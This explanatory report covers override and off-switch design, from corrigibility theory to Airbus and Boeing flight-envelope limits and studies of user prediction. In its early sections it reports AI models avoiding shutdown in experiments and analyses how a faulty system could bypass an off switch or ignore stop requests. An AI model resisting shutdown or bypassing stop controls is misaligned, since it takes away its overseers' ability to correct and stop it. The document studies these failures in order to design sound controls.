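A programming error in the goal is the most awkward case for the off-switch game. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe one is always worth 1. In one case out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the system scores the harmful outcome as +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This harm occurs in 5 per cent of all cases and lowers the average value to the person by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can make up.

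Adding an off switch does not help if the system treats a stop as evidence and wrongly gives harmful actions its highest score. When the user stops an action, the system infers that the action is probably harmful and therefore favors it. The reassuring theorems don't apply here because they assume the system interprets evidence about the user's preferences correctly.

If the programmers instead make the system obey a stop command regardless of its calculations, the person can order the safe action and press stop if the system takes the risky one. She gets 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the system can bypass the point where the switch works, because the faulty version will do so.

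Carey also found a flaw in the test for missing features. Suppose the system mistakenly records two different actions as the same one and always performs the worse of the two. It will predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial period, pass the test, and then do the wrong thing indefinitely. If the better action was shutting down, it will ignore every later request to shut down. Carey therefore argued for a small, separately verified module that checks for stop commands and works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, which is harder to achieve.

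A stop control should probably work regardless of the system's estimates, because people need it most when those estimates are wrong. The autonomy advantage is a better argument for letting a system question an order or suggest alternatives than for letting it ignore a stop.

### When the user and the system know different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a system may do better if it sometimes acts without waiting for the person's decision, even when the person reasons perfectly and both want the same result.

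In one example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether it has legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

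If the assistant always asks, without saying which code it has, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth 1.75. She then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks.

More simply, the designer can have the assistant tell the user which code it has. The assistant can then leave every decision to her, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that a system can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed. If it can't communicate everything, giving the user more information or letting the assistant send slightly longer messages sometimes makes it optimal for the assistant to ask less often. For example, in a variant with three versions of the operating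 system, the assistant should always ask if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, but should run one type of code without asking if she sees the whole number.

These results describe the best joint strategy, which real users are unlikely to work out. Few people would infer what kind of code an assistant has from the fact that it asked. But the results do show that a user's refusal is more informative if she could see what the system saw.

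The system may also have other ways to learn what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the absence of such sources as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are informative. An assistant with access to ten years of someone's correspondence probably doesn't meet this third condition, because it can consult the correspondence instead.

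### Accepting a stop without weighing it

Some recent proposals try to make a system accept a stop without relying on its uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result presupposes a system that is already trying to satisfy a human's preferences, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate objectives instead of a single estimate of what the person wants. Under its definition, an off switch works only if a system that waits and receives an "off" ends up off.

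Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks that some technical fixes of this kind reduce performance too much, and that yielding may be less puzzling than the theory suggests. He gives the example of his dog, which would normally rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but prefers to drop it once he asks. A system could likewise prefer to finish its task unless someone tells it to stop, without having to doubt that the task is worthwhile.

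Tests on AI models give this some support. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and kept answering in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut its rate to 2 per cent. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions also explained how to comply.

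The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, so much of the resistance may have come from it being unclear which instruction took priority. That is easy to fix, and some developers now have written rules on accepting a stop. But a 2 per cent failure rate is still high for a control of last resort, and nothing was at stake in the experiment.

### Telling a preference from a slip

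An override can express a preference, or it can be a slip that the user would take back if she noticed it. Milli and colleagues contrast an owner who takes over from a self-driving car because it is going too fast in the snow with a child who switches it to manual by accident. The car should yield to the owner and not to the child. Formal guarantees often assume that slips don't happen. For example, *Human Control* (2023) proves that a preference-learning system shuts down when it should, but the proof assumes, among other conditions, that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

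Repetition is probably the most useful evidence. If a system is 99 per cent sure its action is good, and its user presses the wrong button 2 per cent of the time, the action is still good with probability 0.67 after one stop, so a system that followed its estimate would carry on. If the user confirms the stop with an independent second press, the probability falls to 0.04. Summer Yue told her email agent to stop three times in three minutes, which nobody could reasonably mistake for a slip.

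Asking a user to confirm an override won't reveal that she has misunderstood what the assistant is doing. If she thinks it is deleting her photographs when it is deleting only duplicates, she will tell it to stop every time it asks. The assistant has to show her what it is doing and see whether she changes her mind. If she has seen the list of duplicates and still says no, the assistant should take that as her preference, even if it can't explain it.

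How well an order fits her earlier ones is weaker evidence. One odd order among hundreds that the system predicted correctly may well be a slip, but it might also be the first sign that she cares about something the model leaves out, like the lawsuit. Several odd orders suggest that she does. A poor fit is therefore a good reason to ask her about the order, but not to overrule her.

Designers could also measure how often users stop the system by mistake, by counting the stops users cancel within a few seconds and asking them the next day about a sample of the rest. The results above come almost entirely from mathematics and simulated people, so error rates of 2 or 40 per cent are only illustrations. Real rates must differ a great deal between a button on a lock screen and a typed sentence.

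The system has to do something while it finds out. If pausing would do little harm, it should stop first and ask afterwards. Pausing a deletion for a minute does almost no harm, even if the user stopped it by mistake, while continuing could destroy something she wanted. The child in the car is a harder case, because switching to manual hands control to someone who can't drive. The car should keep control while it checks who made the request, or pull over if it can. An aircraft can't pull over, which is one reason some designers build in limits that block pilots' errors without the pilot's confirmation.

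## Choosing limits that pilots can or cannot override

Airbus has built hard limits into its airliners since it introduced the A320 in 1988. As long as the sensors and computers work, pilots can't stall an A320, bank it past a set angle or overload its structure, however they move the controls. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, which pilots can exceed by pulling harder. Both aircraft are fly-by-wire, so computers process the pilot's movements before the control surfaces move. Their designers therefore had to decide what a pilot who pulls the controls all the way back wants, and how much of it the aircraft should deliver.

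### How an Airbus interprets the sidestick

An Airbus pilot flies with a sidestick, a small lever beside the seat. According to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the pilot uses it to command an outcome, and the computers work out how to move the control surfaces to produce it. In normal law, the set of rules that applies when everything works, the pilot pulls back to request a higher load factor, which is lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. The load factor is 1 g in level flight and 2.5 g when the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight.

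*Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2016) gives these limits for normal law and describes which of them still apply in alternate law, the mode the computers switch to after certain failures.

| Quantity | Normal law | Alternate law |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to +2.5 g with flaps and wheels up | Still limited |
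| Angle of attack | A maximum set below the stall | No limit |
| Bank | 67° | No limit |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 30° nose-up | No limit |
| Speed | The nose rises automatically near the maximum operating speed | No limit |

The limits on load factor and bank angle are consistent with each other. In a level turn, the load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a 2.5 g turn needs a bank of about 66°.

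The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. Lift increases with this angle up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls and loses lift. As an Airbus nears that point, it passes a threshold called AlphaProt, above which the stick's position sets the angle of attack instead of the load factor. Pulling fully back sets it to AlphaMax, the highest angle the computers allow, and letting go returns the aircraft to AlphaProt. Moving the stick sideways controls the rate of roll up to 33° of bank, and the aircraft keeps its bank when the pilot lets go. Beyond 33°, the stick's position sets the bank angle, so the pilot has to keep holding the stick over to maintain it.

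These limits depend on good measurements. Airbus states that the protections remain after any single failure, but some combinations of failures remove them. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that an A320 changes to alternate law if two of its three air-data computers fail. If all three fail, it changes to direct law, in which the stick moves the surfaces with no protection. This makes sense, because a limit enforced on false data can be worse than no limit. But pilots then lose their protection just when they have a failure to deal with, as on Air France 447 in 2009, whose crew stalled the aircraft after ice blocked its speed sensors.

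### How a 777 pilot passes the limit

As a 777 approaches a limit, the pilot gets audible and visible warnings and has to pull or push harder on the control column. A pilot who keeps pulling can stall or overstress the aircraft. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, adds that the crew can also lift the guard on an overhead switch and shut off the primary flight computers, which connects the pilot's controls directly to the control surfaces. He found no way to do this as easily in an Airbus.

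The type of control may explain part of the difference. Rogers mentions unpublished work by Boeing and the research company Calspan suggesting that rising resistance works poorly as a warning on controls that move only a short distance. If so, Airbus may have had little choice about hard limits once it had chosen a sidestick. Even on the 777, resistance was the only sign that a pilot had passed 2.5 g, and Rogers recommended adding a clearer one.

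### Whether a pilot may need more than 2.5 g

Airbus's main argument concerns a pilot who must climb at once to avoid a hillside. In an older aircraft, the pilot raises the nose at about 3° per second, since a faster pull might stall or overload the aircraft, and then tries to hold the angle at which the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls near a stall, just starts. Few people could do this well in the last seconds before an impact. After an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, investigators calculated that if the crew had held that angle perfectly, the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point of impact and climbing.

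An Airbus pilot can instead pull the stick fully back at once, and the computers hold the best angle or load they allow. Airbus, in *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023), requires the protection to be robust enough for the pilot to "stand on" it in this manoeuvre. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, quotes John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington: "You don't need engineering test pilot skills to fly this airplane."

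Rogers, an A320 captain, argued the opposite for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA). Certification rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 50 per cent more than its limit load, or about 3.8 g for a limit of 2.5 g. He thought a pilot trying to avoid terrain should be allowed to use that margin, because structural integrity "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". He calculated that a lightly loaded A320 might withstand 4.9 g, but conceded that no engineering analysis supported this.

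An aircraft can reach the extra load only at fairly high speeds. The lift a wing can produce before stalling rises with the square of speed, so an aircraft must fly at least 1.58 times its level-flight stall speed to reach 2.5 g. On a normal approach, at about 1.23 times the stall speed, the wing stalls at roughly 1.5 g, so being allowed to pull 3.8 g would not help the pilot.

A higher load limit can greatly reduce the height an aircraft loses while levelling off from a fast dive. If the dive is shallow, the height lost is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (n − 1), where n is the load factor. An aircraft diving at 20° and 290 knots loses about 290 feet at 2.5 g and 160 feet at 3.8 g, assuming its speed stays constant and the pilot reaches the full load at once. Evans reports that 100 feet is the difference between surviving and dying in most terrain accidents.

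One crew survived by pulling much harder than 2.5 g. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell from about 40,000 to 9,000 feet in two minutes after an engine problem. Its crew pulled about 5 g during the dive, which tore off large parts of the tail, but they landed safely in San Francisco. Lauber replied that an Airbus would have given up height to keep its speed when the trouble began, so the dive would never have started. He said the aim was to keep aircraft out of situations that require more than 2.5 g, but conceded that there were probably circumstances the designers had not foreseen.

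Rogers argued more broadly that hard limits replace pilots' errors with designers' errors. In Warsaw in 1993, an A320 skidded along a wet runway with too little weight on its wheels for the computers to register a landing. They kept reverse thrust locked out, and the aircraft ran out of runway. He also pointed to the F-16 fighter, whose hard limits did not allow for a deep stall that pilots later encountered. Its computers blocked the control movements needed to recover. Until the designers added a manual override, the pilots could only eject.

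Rogers proposed an override button on the sidestick. One press would raise the load limit to 3 g, and a second would raise it to 3.5 g. Lauber objected that the extra load could push an aircraft already close to stalling into a full stall, and that nobody had the data to develop training for the button. The stall risk is a good reason to keep some protections on when the pilot presses the button. If a designer raised the load limit but left the angle-of-attack limit in place, pressing the button should not make a stall any easier.

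A pilot who overrides the 2.5 g load limit gets a tighter pull-out, at some risk to the structure. Overriding the angle-of-attack limit, however, is useful mainly when the sensors are wrong, because going past the stalling angle reduces lift.

### Tests of the terrain escape

ALPA's committee compared the two designs in flight by having pilots simulate terrain escapes in an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle. Neither aircraft had a distinct advantage when the pilots applied set control inputs, but pilots aiming for particular values in the pull-up reached them faster and more consistently in the A330. The 777 could raise its nose faster and reach a higher load, so it spent less time below its starting height, but it did not necessarily lose less height.

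The evaluation team preferred soft limits anyway. Rogers called this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility that a pilot would one day need performance the designers had ruled out. The tests provided little evidence about that, because they used sound aircraft and pilots who knew what was coming. They do weaken the claim that hard limits put pilots at much of a disadvantage in an ordinary terrain escape.

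The committee also found that no US airline flying these Airbuses followed the recommended procedure of pulling fully back, because none thought it prudent. The airlines did not trust the aircraft to do what its designers said it would, so the main benefit of the hard limit went unused. The committee advised them to adopt the procedure. It also suggested that Boeing's computers treat an abrupt pull as a request for maximum performance and supply the best pitch rate, while still letting the pilot pull further. The 777 would then infer the pilot's intent more as an Airbus does, but without the hard limits.

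Even a well-chosen limit can be wrong for the aircraft's condition. Ice on the wings can make an aircraft stall below its fixed AlphaMax, so the computers may allow an angle of attack that is too high. Lombaerts and colleagues tested software that recalculated the limits during flight, with airline crews flying difficult approaches and landings in a simulator at Delft. The sidestick's resistance also changed with the limits, so crews could feel when they were close to one. The researchers concluded that the system significantly supported the crews. The feedback seems important because a pilot who has learned one limit in training can't otherwise tell that it has moved.

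### The Hudson ditching

In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549, an A320, shortly after it took off from New York's LaGuardia airport. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Early in the emergency, he had started the auxiliary power unit, a small onboard generator. The FAA credits this unit and the engines' remaining rotation with keeping the aircraft in normal law.

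Sullenberger meant to stay safely above the lowest speed that Airbus pilots normally select, known as VLS. In its 2010 final report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the aircraft flew 15 to 19 knots below that speed during the last 200 feet. The spoken low-speed warning never sounded, because the software gave priority to the repeated warnings about the ground. The angle-of-attack protection came on and stayed on until the aircraft hit the water. It let Sullenberger pull the stick fully back at a dangerously low speed without stalling.

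But the software also raised the nose less than he commanded. Just before touchdown, a pilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes NTSB material describing a damping term in the protection software, which reduces slow swings in height and speed. Below 100 feet, this term weakened the nose-up response as Sullenberger pulled the stick further back. The aircraft's angle of attack was still below AlphaMax when the stick was fully back. The aircraft hit the water descending at 13 feet per second, compared with the 3.5 assumed in certification, and the impact broke open the rear fuselage.

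According to the FAA, the protection inhibited the flare. The NTSB put more weight on the low speed, which it found contributed to the difficulty in flaring, the high descent rate and the damage. Both explanations can be true, because the protection would not have activated at the recommended speed. Letting the pilot override the protection would have been a poor remedy, because a stall at that height could have dropped the aircraft onto the river.

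The pilots did not know that the software could weaken their inputs, and Airbus's training did not cover it. They had reason to expect that pulling fully back would give them the maximum angle. The NTSB concluded that training on this would help pilots understand how the aircraft responds, and recommended that Airbus operators provide it.

### Qantas 72 and the false spikes

Three months before the ditching, false data made an Airbus A330 dive twice over the Indian Ocean. Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers when one of its three air-data units began sending occasional wildly wrong values, or spikes. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traced the dives to a gap in the software that checked the angle of attack.

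The computers normally used the average of the readings from units 1 and 2. If either reading differed sharply from the other two, they switched to a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled almost every kind of fault, but not several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. When unit 1 produced that pattern, the computers wrongly detected a dangerously high angle of attack and pushed the nose down.

The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. The dives injured at least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously hurt. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, Captain Kevin Sullivan pulled fully back and got no response for almost two seconds. He then let go and made small nose-up movements until he regained control, a technique he had learned in the US Navy. He doubted that most pilots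 would do this instinctively. The computers pushed the nose down again less than three minutes later, while the crew were still working through the warnings.

An override button would almost certainly not have prevented the injuries from the first dive, because they happened before any pilot could have diagnosed the fault. It might have prevented the second dive if the crew had known which protection to switch off. The danger arose because the protection could move the aircraft as well as restrict the pilot. Systems with soft limits can have the same problem. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software acting on a false angle of attack repeatedly pushed the nose down.

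### Two frozen sensors at Perpignan and over Spain

The computers compare three sensors, which works well when one is wrong. If two freeze at about the same angle, the computers can reject the one that works. This happened on an A320 near Perpignan in 2008 and on an A321 over northern Spain in 2014, with similar frozen readings but opposite effects.

The A320 was on a check flight at the end of a lease, with seven people on board. Ground staff had rinsed it three days earlier, apparently without properly covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got in and froze during the flight, fixing two of the sensors at 4.2° and 3.7°, normal angles for cruising. The crew did not know this when they set out to check that the angle-of-attack protection worked. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigators' report, they slowed down at about 4,000 feet, although the manual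 required at least 10,000 feet for the test. The captain pulled the sidestick fully back, expecting the protection to come on. It never did, because the frozen sensors still indicated cruising flight.

As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to its full nose-up position. The third sensor then triggered a stall warning at 99 knots. The captain added full power and pushed the stick forward, but conflicting speed data made the computers change to direct law, in which the automatic trim stops working. A message to trim by hand appeared, but the crew did not do so, and the captain could not get the nose down with the trim still fully nose-up. The aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing everyone on board.

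This crew relied on the limit, much as Airbus intended. But they were testing whether the protection worked, and they ran the test at such a low altitude that their safety depended on it working.

Six years later, two sensors on Lufthansa flight 1829 froze at about 4.5° as it climbed away from Bilbao with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigator, explains why this reading had the opposite effect. AlphaProt falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. By the time the A321 neared 31,000 feet, AlphaProt was down to 4.2°, slightly below the frozen reading. The co-pilot noticed odd speed indications and disengaged the autopilot. The protection immediately came on and lowered the nose.

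The co-pilot pulled back, but the aircraft kept descending at up to 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds, the captain took over and pulled fully back, which levelled the aircraft at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet lower than before. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

This is because the protection treats the stick position as a request for an angle, and the computers pitch the aircraft to bring the measured angle to the requested one. The measurement was frozen, so the pilot had to request an angle at least as high as the frozen reading to stop the nose going down. As the aircraft sped up in the dive, AlphaProt and AlphaMax both fell, so the same stick position requested a lower angle and the pilot had to pull further. At a high enough speed, AlphaMax would fall below the frozen reading, and even pulling fully back would not stop the dive. Airbus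 warned airlines about this danger a month later.

### Switching off sensors to remove a limit

The Lufthansa crew found no procedure for the situation in their handbook. They reset two flight computers, which changed nothing, and then exchanged text messages with the airline's engineers. The engineers first suggested switching off air data reference 3, the unit that processes the third sensor's signal. Its reading was the only correct one, but it disagreed with the other two, so the suggestion seemed sensible. Switching the unit off had no effect because the computers had already rejected its reading.

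The aircraft had automatically sent all three readings to the ground about seven minutes after the dive began. About 40 minutes later, the engineers suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew then switched off air data reference 2. With unit 3 already rejected, the computers had only one source left and changed to alternate law, which has no angle-of-attack protection. About 55 minutes after the dive began, the captain no longer had to pull on the stick, and the autopilot worked again.

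So crews could override the limit by removing the data it depended on. Airbus had already described this in *AOA Blocked* (2012), a temporary addition to the flight manual, but only for A320-family aircraft with particular modifications. In December 2014 it extended the procedure to all its A320-family, A330 and A340 aircraft, and the European regulator made it mandatory. Crews were to leave one air data reference on and switch off the other two. This works whichever sensors have frozen, so crews don't have to work out which one is right.

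Crews still have to recognise when to use it. The clearest sign is that the nose keeps dropping while the pilot pulls fully back and the speed is above VLS. Earlier signs appear on the speed display, where coloured strips mark the speeds that correspond to AlphaProt and AlphaMax. On the A320 family, for example, the AlphaProt strip may jump by more than 30 knots in a turn with the autopilot on. Crews must also be ready for what they lose in alternate law, including stall protection and automatic thrust control.

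In *Overspeed event with crew take-over and OEB49 application*, Airbus reported six improper uses of the procedure and no proper ones in the years after December 2014. Two crews applied it after a normal 20-knot movement of the strip in a turn. In another case, an A340 at 38,000 feet suddenly lost much of its tailwind and went too fast. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled up sharply, which made the AlphaProt strip rise. The crew took this for a sensor fault and switched off two air data references. The engines stayed at idle for 32 seconds while the aircraft climbed and slowed, and the stall warning sounded four times. The crew recovered and switched the units back on.

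When a fault is very rare, even careful crews are likely to make this kind of mistake. Suppose crews need the override once in 100 million flight hours, and a similar but harmless event happens once in 100,000. If they misread only 1 per cent of the harmless events, they will misuse the override ten times for every time they need it. Practice should help, but Airbus told airlines not to teach the procedure in simulators, because simulators could not reproduce the fault properly and bad imitations had probably contributed to the misuse.

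Airbus's eventual remedy left the decision to the software. Regulators required more robust sensors and two new checks on the affected aircraft, after which airlines had to withdraw the procedure. One check looks for sensors that have frozen together. The other, called a watchdog, compares the aircraft's motion with what the protection is doing and switches the protection off if they don't match. The watchdog operates only at high speed, but it doesn't depend on identifying the fault, so it should also catch some faults that nobody has predicted. This partly answers Rogers's objection that designers can't foresee everything.

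### Weighing rare failures against prevented stalls

The ATSB reported in 2011 that Qantas 72 was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. A single event gives only a rough idea of the underlying rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about one in five million hours to one in a billion.

The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" because a worse outcome from the same flaw was very unlikely. It found the rate acceptable for that category, though the same rate would have been unacceptable for a failure that was likely to destroy the aircraft. Lufthansa 1829 is harder to classify because it injured nobody, but the same fault could have been catastrophic if the aircraft had gone fast enough for the stick to stop working.

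Airbus listed only two improper activations of the angle-of-attack protection in 31 years, one on an A330 in 2012 and the one on the Lufthansa flight. That count looks too low, because it leaves out Qantas 72, where false angle-of-attack data also triggered the protection. A count of activations would also miss Perpignan, where the protection failed to come on. Even with these events included, failures of the protection have been very rare.

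The accidents that the protection has prevented are harder to count, because these flights usually end normally and nobody can say how many would otherwise have ended in a stall. BEA, the French accident investigator, describes one example in *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed* (2014). An Air France A321 approaching Paris in 2012 lost speed without the crew noticing, and the protection activated. The aircraft landed undamaged.

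Airbus claims that the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection have 89 per cent fewer loss-of-control accidents. But the generations it compares differ in much else, including their displays, warning systems and engines, and training has changed over the same decades. The figure also doesn't show whether hard or soft limits are safer, because Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft with envelope protection.

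The dangers have changed since Rogers and Lauber argued in 1999. Flying a sound aircraft into terrain was then the leading cause of fatal accidents, so pilots' need to pull up harder seemed pressing. African Pilot (2026) reports that between 2019 and 2024, loss of control overtook such crashes as the main contributor to aviation deaths worldwide. This strengthens the case for preventing stalls, though some loss-of-control accidents began with faulty systems.

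On this evidence, a hard limit on angle of attack is probably worth having if the software can detect false data and withdraw the limit by itself. With good sensors, the limit prevents almost nothing that a pilot would want to do. The off-switch analysis of user error also supports letting the computers prevail here, because a pilot who stalls an airliner has nearly always made a mistake. A manual override is still useful for faults that the software misses. It should be a single, clearly labelled control that a crew can use without knowing how the software compares three sensors and rejects one.

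The hard limit on load is less clearly justified, because it denies pilots performance that the structure can probably support. Pilots very rarely need that performance, and no records show how often a pilot with Rogers's button would use it well.

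## Helping users foresee what the system will do

A pilot who can override the software still has to realise, often within seconds, that it is about to do the wrong thing. Designers can help with previews of the next action, displays of the system's current state, explanations, or rules simple enough to remember. Each helps with something different, and some can make a system feel more predictable without improving users' predictions.

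### An experiment with a changing toolbar

Designers often have to choose between a simple rule that users can learn and a more accurate one that they can't. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested this choice in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, with 23 people who knew Office-style programs well. A modified version of Microsoft Word showed each person a picture of a button to find and click. The button was always in a pop-up menu, but an extra toolbar in the top right corner, holding eight buttons at a time, might also have a copy.

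The toolbar held the button the participant needed either 50 or 70 per cent of the time. Under the predictable rule, it showed the eight buttons the participant had used most recently. Under the unpredictable rule, its contents changed at random to simulate an algorithm too complex to understand. Each participant made 60 clicks under each of the four combinations of accuracy and predictability, then rated the toolbar on seven-point scales.

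| | Random, 50% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 50% | Predictable, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 196 s | 176 s | 199 s | 177 s |
| Used the toolbar when it held the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| Felt in control | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| Knew when the toolbar would help | 1.95 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| Found it frustrating | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |

Predictability and accuracy raised people's feeling of control by similar amounts, 1.0 and 0.86 points on average. But only accuracy made people faster, by about 10 per cent, and only accuracy made them use the toolbar more. People found a random toolbar that was right 70 per cent of the time more useful and less frustrating than a predictable one that was right half the time, although the researchers had expected predictability to have the larger effect on satisfaction and use.

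This result probably depends on the fact that a wrong toolbar did little harm. The original buttons stayed in place, so a user who ignored the toolbar missed only a possible shortcut, and one who checked it without finding the button she wanted lost only a moment. In terms of Horvitz's rule, Cw was close to zero, so the user had little reason to care which 30 per cent of cases the toolbar would get wrong, whereas she would care a great deal if the same software were deleting her email.

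An earlier paper, *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006), compared a toolbar that held copies of buttons with a design whose changes were harder to ignore because it moved buttons out of their menus. Moving should have saved more clicks, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach. However, the remaining buttons shifted to fill the gaps, and some users became disoriented. In a speed test, eight people were significantly faster with the copies than with ordinary Word, while the gain from moving buttons fell just short of significance. The two designs did not differ significantly in speed, so the evidence against moving buttons comes more from what users said than from how fast they worked.

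How often a menu changes may matter too. The 2006 paper compares two older studies of menus that move popular items to the top. Menus that changed once per session helped people, but menus that could change after every click did worse than fixed ones. The paper suggests that frequent changes make even a simple rule harder to predict.

Neither experiment included a prediction task. The closest evidence comes from eye tracking in 22 extra runs of the 2008 experiment. People looked at the toolbar without finding the button 41 per cent of the time under the random rule and 34 per cent under the predictable one. Someone who always looked would fail to find it 40 per cent of the time on average, so the predictable rule seems to have helped people decide when to look, though the sample was too small to be sure.

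### When a system only feels predictable

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) measured both how predictable people felt a system was and what they predicted it would do. They divide the feeling of predictability into three facets. The epistemic facet is whether users feel they have seen enough of the system to know how it behaves. The aleatory facet is whether its behaviour seems consistent rather than random. The effective facet is whether users feel able, overall, to tell what it will do.

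Their questionnaire has two statements for each facet, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." Users rate each from 1 to 7, and the overall score is the average. The researchers cut 60 candidate statements to six with the help of experts, interviews and a study of 200 people. In that study, an imaginary program sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. People rated a consistent version about two points higher than a very inconsistent one, so the scale picks up large differences. They answered the three pairs of statements so similarly (the correlations were about 0.9) that a single score is usually enough.

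Another 200 people then took part in a study of a real program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It added up a score for each word and made some odd mistakes, such as labelling "I do not like it!" negative but "I don't like it!" positive. Everyone saw the program's labels for 20 reviews, half of them wrong, then predicted its labels for 20 new ones before filling in the questionnaire.

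Some people also saw how much each word had mattered, either as a heatmap that coloured the words or as a bar chart. Both gave the same information. People who saw the heatmap rated the program as more predictable but were no better at predicting it. The study shows that the look of an explanation can change how predictable a system feels without changing how well people can predict it. It doesn't show that explanations in general make a system feel more predictable, because it isn't clear whether the heatmap raised the ratings or the bar chart lowered them.

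Randomness had the opposite effect. Two groups of 25 saw versions in which random noise changed the word scores, and they predicted significantly worse than people who saw the stable version. But they didn't rate the program as significantly less predictable. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest drop in the ratings. Still, the examples included repeated sentences so that people could notice inconsistent answers, and apparently that wasn't enough to lower their ratings significantly.

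Across all 200 people, the correlation between how well they felt they could predict the program and the share of predictions they got right was only 0.05. After allowing for other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program did predict it somewhat better, while people who trusted it more predicted it worse. A designer therefore can't use a trust survey to find out whether users know what a system will do.

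Schuff and colleagues suspect that people used their own opinion of each review to predict the program's answer. People have no such opinion about whether a blue circle belongs in class A, which may be why they noticed inconsistency in the first study. An email assistant is more like the review program, because its user knows what she would do with each message and can easily mistake that for knowledge of what the assistant will do.

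### Automation surprises in the cockpit

Pilots train for months on their automation and can still misjudge it, partly because of modes, which are settings that change how a system responds or what goal it is set to reach. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode confusion to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and difficulty with prediction. The chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* explains that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

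In the early 1990s, Woods and Sarter studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a planned route and descent by itself. They sent a survey to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these figures could be too high.

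Twenty-eight of the pilots' reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For example, if a pilot selected a fixed rate of climb so steep that the speed left its target range, the software switched to a mode that gave priority to speed. This protected the aircraft, but it could change the rate of climb dramatically without anyone touching the controls. In nine other reports, the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent. One crew had forgotten to update the cruising altitude in the computer, and by the time they worked this out, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots.

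Woods and Sarter then put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had line experience, averaging about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Most managed the routine tasks without trouble, but unusual situations exposed gaps:

- Sixteen of the 20 described an incomplete procedure for abandoning a take-off at 40 knots. They would have pulled the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, which pushes them forward again below 64 knots.
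- Only five expected both of the main mode indications that appear during the take-off run.
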